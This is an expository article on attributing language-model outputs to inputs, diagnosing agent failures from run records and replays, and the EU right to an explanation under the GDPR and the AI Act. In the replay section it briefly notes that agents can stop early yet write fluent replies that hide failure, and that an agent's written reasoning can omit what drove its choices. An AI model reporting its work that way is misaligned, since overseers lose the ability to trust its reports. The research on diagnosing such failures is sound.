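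The probability of the paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is less than one in a billion, so researchers usually work with its logarithm. This probability applies only to the exact wording, and a paraphrase counts as a different output. The scores therefore partly explain the choice of words rather than the claim about refunds.

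The features could be tokens, sentences or passages. Removing a single token can make the text nonsensical. Scoring whole passages avoids this and takes less computation, but it doesn't show which sentence mattered.

Developers often put several worked examples in a prompt, and it is hard to measure how much each one contributes to the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 without examples and 0.9 with either or both of two examples. Removing one example leaves the probability at 0.9, so a deletion test gives each a score of zero, while the Shapley value splits the 0.4 gain equally and gives each 0.2. In other cases, the model is influenced by a pattern that no single example contains, such as the correct option always being A.

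The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Exact SHAP scores require a value for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 passages, that means 1,048,576 runs of the model, or 12 days at one run per second. For 1,000 tokens, it would take about 10³⁰¹ runs, which no computer could finish. Sampling random orders of the features gives an estimate, but 100 orders of 1,000 tokens still take about 100,000 runs.

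### Why the model preferred the wrong token

Contrastive attribution is much cheaper because it works backward through the network from one number. It asks why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied it to failures on four standard benchmarks, in these steps:

1. Find the first token at which the model's answer goes wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked them.
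2. Find a contrast token that would have put the answer back on course.
3. Subtract the contrast token's score, before softmax, from the wrong token's score. Tan and colleagues kept only cases where the difference exceeded 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the other.
4. Divide this difference among the tokens of the input with a version of LRP, the method that passes a score back through the layers. A positive share favours the wrong token and a negative share favours the right one.

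In one case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without any commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have avoided the error. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against writing a comma, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen3-0.6B it did not.

Tan and colleagues could explain most of the failures they analysed in following instructions, writing code and completing agent tasks from the scores alone. The most common pattern, as in the travel plan, was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input. Failures in mathematics were much harder to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced how the scores passed from layer to layer. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then added 0 as the next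 digit, although the value is about 1.41. Every token of the problem can get a sensible score without the scores showing where the calculation of the power went wrong. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons.

A failure counts as "explained" here if two researchers judged that the scores revealed its cause, which is partly a test of plausibility. Before discussing their definitions, the researchers agreed on whether a failure was explained in 71% of the instruction cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. Afterwards they agreed on 88% of a set of coding cases. A masking test on 60 failures is better evidence of faithfulness. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens, 1.7 on average, always stopped the model from ranking the wrong token first. When plain gradients were used to score the tokens, this took 3.7 tokens on average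 and didn't always work.

The method also applies to only a minority of failures, with 17–41% yielding a usable pair of tokens, depending on the benchmark. In about two-thirds of the instruction and agent failures, the researchers found no single token whose replacement would have corrected the answer. These are likely to include failures in which an agent's small errors add up over many steps.

### A score for the whole response

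Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing one output token. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ].

The denominator is the average probability of the original response when each token in the model's vocabulary takes that position. Replacements that fit the rest of the prompt count for more in the average.

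Suppose a response has probability 0.6 when the prompt contains the actual token and 0.1 when it contains the only plausible alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes both tokens equally likely, the denominator is 0.35 and the score is log(0.6/0.35), or 0.54. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 99% certain, the denominator is 0.595 and the score is 0.008. Swapping the tokens lowers the response's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 in both cases, so a score near zero can mean that a token was easy to guess, even if changing it would have a large effect on the response.

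A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. One prompt began with "Passage:", stated that the Cassini probe was launched in 1997, and asked for the launch date. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the year but then rambled about declarative sentences. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. Changing "Passage" to either "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a coherent answer.

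Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models on seven prompts. On four tests of faithfulness, their score usually performed about as well as or better than LIME and four other methods. The number of calculations grows in proportion to prompt length, but it is large even for short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million calculations, more than exact Shapley values require for 20 passages. To reduce this number, they suggest averaging over only the most likely replacement tokens.

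### Diagnosis from an agent's record

An agent that changes airline bookings might look up a customer, search for flights, cancel one booking and make another. Its record contains each action, each tool's reply and often some written reasoning. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attribution on a fixed classifier with diagnosis from such records.

The classifier sorted job advertisements into IT and other jobs. When the researchers altered the advertisements slightly, the new rankings of important words correlated with the originals at 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. These correlations measure how stable the rankings are, but not how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning.

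GPT-5 read the record of each agent run without seeing the outcome, and flagged violations in six categories. On 50 airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on booking details that had since changed. GPT-5 flagged this in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

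These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Even with the first set of counts, a gap this large would arise by chance in a given category about 3% of the time, and the chance of seeing one in at least one of the six categories is higher. Faulty tool calls, another category, were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents often recover from them. On a second benchmark, of web tasks, agents chose the wrong tool only in failed runs, but just two of the 33 runs succeeded.

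Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and calculated SHAP scores for it. Departing from the user's goal ranked first and losing track of the state ranked second. They conclude that attribution can summarize what matters across many runs but cannot locate the fault in a single run.

That may well be true, but this experiment could not have disproved it, because the flags don't record when anything happened and no method could have used them to locate a step. The researchers also didn't apply attribution to the agent's own choices or compare GPT-5's flags with known causes of failure. More usefully, they propose that an explanation of a run should come with the evidence for it, such as the relevant tool calls and replies, and the results of checks such as replaying the run.

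### Finding the agent and the step responsible

Testing a diagnosis requires failures whose causes are known. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and look for the earliest such error. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs to label these errors, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

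Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o did not have the solution to the original task. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and people designed one by hand.

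| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the generated systems, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the step. Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the solution, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Finding the agent is easier because one agent usually takes many steps. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero in logs of more than about 90 steps. A rough location may still be useful, and on the hand-built system the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time.

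Newer methods do much better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the best published step accuracies as 52% on the generated systems and 28% on the hand-built one. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains of 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points over the strongest competing method in its own comparison. The method feeds the log to a language model, records the model's activations at each step, and ranks the steps with a second network trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. The ranking can show a developer where to look, but it doesn't explain why those steps rank highest.

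A method can also score well by favoring the positions where labels tend to be. *StepFinder* (2026), another trained network, gets part of its accuracy from a built-in preference for early steps. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. On three sets of the agents' runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67–96% of the time, while their method, based on the agent's activations, was right 12–53% of the time.

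The rule works because, when an agent gives up, the convention is to label the point where it did so as the decisive one. When researchers told a language-model judge about this convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Many of its "errors" had come from using a different definition of "decisive". On Who&When, always choosing the best fixed position is right only 16% of the time for the generated systems and 12% for the hand-built one, so the best published methods have learned more than position.

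### Replaying a run with one change

Even a complete record of an agent's actions does not show why it took them. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels the wrong one of a customer's two bookings. The record contains the customer's message, the list of bookings and the cancellation. From this record, the model may have misread the date, or it may tend to cancel whichever booking is listed first. The agent's written reasoning might mention the date, but such reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice.

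A record may not even show that a run failed, since an agent can stop early and still write a polite, fluent reply. Naagarajan and Streif had the language model Mistral-24B judge such records, and it labeled 99% of the runs failures. Its probabilities ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. Comparing the agent's activations with those from successful runs worked better, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. But if 5% of runs fail and the threshold wrongly flags 10% of successful ones, only a quarter of the alerts are real failures.

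Replay can distinguish the two explanations of the cancellation. A developer restores the situation just before the cancellation, reverses the order of the bookings and runs the agent again. Because agents vary from run to run, the developer also needs replays with nothing changed. If the agent cancels the wrong booking in nine of ten unchanged replays but only two of ten with the order reversed, the order had a large effect. If the rates are similar, the developer can try changing the wording of the date.

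Finding out whether the cancellation caused the whole task to fail takes a separate test, in which the developer replaces the cancellation with the correct one and lets the agent continue. Jin and colleagues use this kind of replay to define a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues' definition is looser because it assumes that the later steps are also corrected, whereas a real agent might make a new mistake.

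Naagarajan and Streif used replay to apply a stricter test. In each failed run, they looked for the step that made success impossible, meaning the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their main set (11%) had such a step. In the rest, the task could still have been completed when the agent stopped. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% to 87%. Where a step was confirmed, always naming the last step was hardly better than guessing.

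Some failures have no single cause. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and also charges the wrong card, correcting either action alone still leaves the task failed, so neither error is decisive by the replay definition. Redundant features cause the same problem in deletion tests, and the developer has to change both actions together to detect it. Runs with several errors are common. In TRAIL, a benchmark of 143 agent records, 81% contain more than one labelled error.

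Replay also requires restoring everything the agent could see and change. This is easy in a simulated airline with a copy of the database, but much harder if the agent has sent emails or used a live website, where the same action may get a different result the next day.

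## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

People turned down by a model usually cannot rerun it to check an explanation, as a developer can, so they have to rely on what the company discloses. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract that cost €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what EU law requires companies to tell people in this position.

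### What the credit assessor told CK

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known in the case as CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, guarantees this information to people subject to automated decisions. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

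D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not explain how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

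The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. She had reason to check, because the score D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

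### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" means. The word for "meaningful" differs between the GDPR's official language versions. The Dutch version uses "useful", the Romanian "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to contest it and give their own view of it. The Court concluded that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles D&B had actually applied to her data.

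The explanation CK receives must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that its system is complicated, but it does not necessarily have to reveal the full algorithm. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind, although the Court did not make such explanations compulsory.

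D&B must also explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had sent CK. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. To check D&B's explanation herself, CK would need other people's scores, and she has no automatic right to them.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because the interests must be weighed case by case. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court only interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

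### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right without this restriction, so it can also cover a loan officer who makes a decision on the basis of a model's score. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if three conditions hold:

- The decision relies on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. These include recruitment, education and, as the law firm COBALT notes, creditworthiness assessment. The right excludes safety components of infrastructure such as roads and power supply, as another law firm, Steptoe, explains.
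- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The request goes to the deployer, the organization using the system. In a case like CK's, this might be the phone company, which may know little about how the credit agency calculates its scores. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so someone in CK's position would probably still rely on the GDPR.

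It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published nine days earlier, postponed much of it. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so the right has formally existed since August 2026.

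However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone it. The timetable does not settle which reading is correct. The postponed sections also contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems and their suppliers' duties, so a deployer that receives a request before December 2027 may lack the information to answer it.

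### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a phone company gives applicants points for three factors and accepts anyone whose total is at least 35. Maria is 28 and lives in a district where many people have unpaid bills. The company's file says she has lived at her address for two years, but she has lived there for four.

| Factor | Rule | Maria's points | Average points | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
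| Age | 10 points under 30, otherwise 20 | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| District | 5, 15 or 25 points, depending on unpaid bills | 5 | 11 | −6 |
| Time at address | 5 points per full year, up to 20 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Total | | 25 | 43 | −18 |

Because the rule adds up points, the SHAP score for each factor is Maria's points for that factor minus the average. A SHAP list would show her that the company used all three factors and that each lowered her score compared with the average applicant, with time at address ranked last. Yet correcting the mistake in her time at address would give her 10 more points, for a total of 35, and the company would have to accept her. The GDPR also entitles Maria to a copy of her data, where she could find the wrong entry, but the SHAP list would give her the impression that it hardly mattered.

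A counterfactual could point Maria directly to the mistake: "If you had lived at your address for four years instead of two, we would have accepted you." But she would also have reached 35 points if she had been 30, or if she had lived in a district worth 15 points. All three statements are true, and each changes one factor by 10 points. If the company gives her only the one about age, she can object to the use of age, but she learns nothing about her address record or district.

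With the plain rule and her own points, Maria can spot the mistake, work out that correcting it would change the decision, and object to the use of age or district. The Court's objection to complex formulas would not apply to three lines of simple addition. CK could not work anything out from D&B's statement about "equal weighting", which sounds like a plain rule but contains no points or threshold.

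A SHAP list alone is weak under the Court's test because it does not show how different data would have affected the decision. A single counterfactual does show this, but it may leave out most of the data the company used, and the Court also requires the company to identify that data. Giving Maria all three counterfactuals would solve this problem, but with hundreds of factors there would be far too many counterfactuals to list and no short rule to state.

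### How much the law asks for

Günther and colleagues proved that many explanations of a single decision do not establish how a complex model behaves in other cases. They consider current methods of this kind unsuited to the high-risk decisions that Article 86 covers.

The opposing view is that the law requires much less than a full account of the model. Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the Court accepted under the GDPR that a company need not disclose its whole algorithm. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) similarly thought that an early draft of the AI Act required enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer science sense. However, they were discussing other provisions of the draft and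 wrote before the judgment in CK's case.

Maria's counterfactual can be true despite the theorems. If the company has run its model with four years instead of two, it knows what the result would have been. The theorems concern what else she can infer, such as whether three years at her address and a different district would also have been enough. The Court did not say that an explanation must let her predict this, so the strict view goes further than the judgment.

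But reading the law too narrowly would defeat its purpose. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026), which had called for the right in Article 86, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The Court gave the GDPR right the same purpose. A true statement about Maria's age does not help her do this if she needs to challenge her address record.

### When the company chooses the explanation

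Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in disputes because the company chooses which one to give. They distinguish these adversarial situations from cooperative ones, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most useful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to provide one that is hard to contest.

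The argument's premise is that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is true. Yet a complex model has no single true reason for its output, and the company can pick from methods and settings that give different explanations. It also chooses the model and, for SHAP, the people it compares the applicant with. If it compared Maria only with other applicants under 30, her age would get a score of zero, because applicants under 30 all receive the same 10 points for age. The company could defend this comparison as fair, and an outsider could not prove it wrong. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated.

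To show how much choice a company has, Bordt and colleagues used a standard dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features. A typical complex model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For two models with similar accuracy, 76% and 74%, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first also worked for the second. On data about diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the same prediction depending on the model.

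The comparisons between models show that a company choosing between equally accurate models is also choosing between explanations. They do not show that the explanations were wrong. The experiments use small public datasets and do not measure how often real companies take advantage of this choice.

Bordt and colleagues also explain why people may have more reason to trust a human expert's explanations than these. Someone who regularly explains decisions to the same people risks their reputation if the explanations turn out to be false. A refused applicant often gets one explanation and has no way to test it. CK had an unusual advantage because the score D&B sent her plainly contradicted the refusal. A subtler mismatch would have been harder for her to notice. The Court did not find that D&B had meant to mislead her.

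A regulator could choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. Bordt and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer one reasonable method over another, so the regulator's choice would be a convention. But because the regulator has no stake in the dispute, the company would have less room to pick a convenient explanation. The company could still choose the model.

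### Interpretable models, outside tests and certification

Bordt and colleagues recommend that examiners ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions. Examiners would need to run the model anyway to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. With that access, they could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age. Under Maria's rule, someone with 15 points from the other two factors would be refused at 29 and accepted at 30, so the test would reveal the effect of age without any explanation. Examiners could also compare approval rates between groups, using data the company had not selected.

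Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can learn this way, and they warn that a thorough examination takes considerable staff and money. Testing also cannot replace an explanation for Maria, because only she knows that the entry "two years" is false. The model handles that entry as the company intended, so an examiner would find nothing wrong.

Another proposal is to certify that a system performs well, rather than explain how it works. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want qualified experts to follow agreed protocols to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the system because of its record, without having to believe an explanation of its inner workings. Afroogh and colleagues do not reject explanation tools for other purposes, such as debugging.

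Certification suits tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it does for many medical diagnoses. Credit decisions are harder to check, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid. A certificate also describes a system's overall performance. A system that is right for 95% of applicants is wrong for one in 20, and the certificate does not help Maria find out whether she is one of them. It also would not satisfy the GDPR or Article 86, which give rights to the individual.

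The AI Act's timetable shows that certification can be slow to arrange. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to delays in technical standards and in the national frameworks for assessing whether systems comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had wanted to start the high-risk rules only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

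An interpretable model, the kind Rudin recommends, is the best of these options for a decision based on a few facts about a person. Maria can use its short rule to find the mistake in her record, and an examiner can use the same rule to see that age and district affect the decision. The company still chooses the factors and the threshold, but everyone can see and dispute those choices. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, though they know of no research that has tested such models in disputes between parties with opposed interests.

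The company may lose some accuracy, and it may object that publishing the rule would help competitors or help applicants game it. Under the judgment, it could take the trade-secret objection to the data protection authority or a court. If allowed to withhold the points, it could still give Maria a counterfactual for each of the three factors, which would be enough for her to find the mistake.
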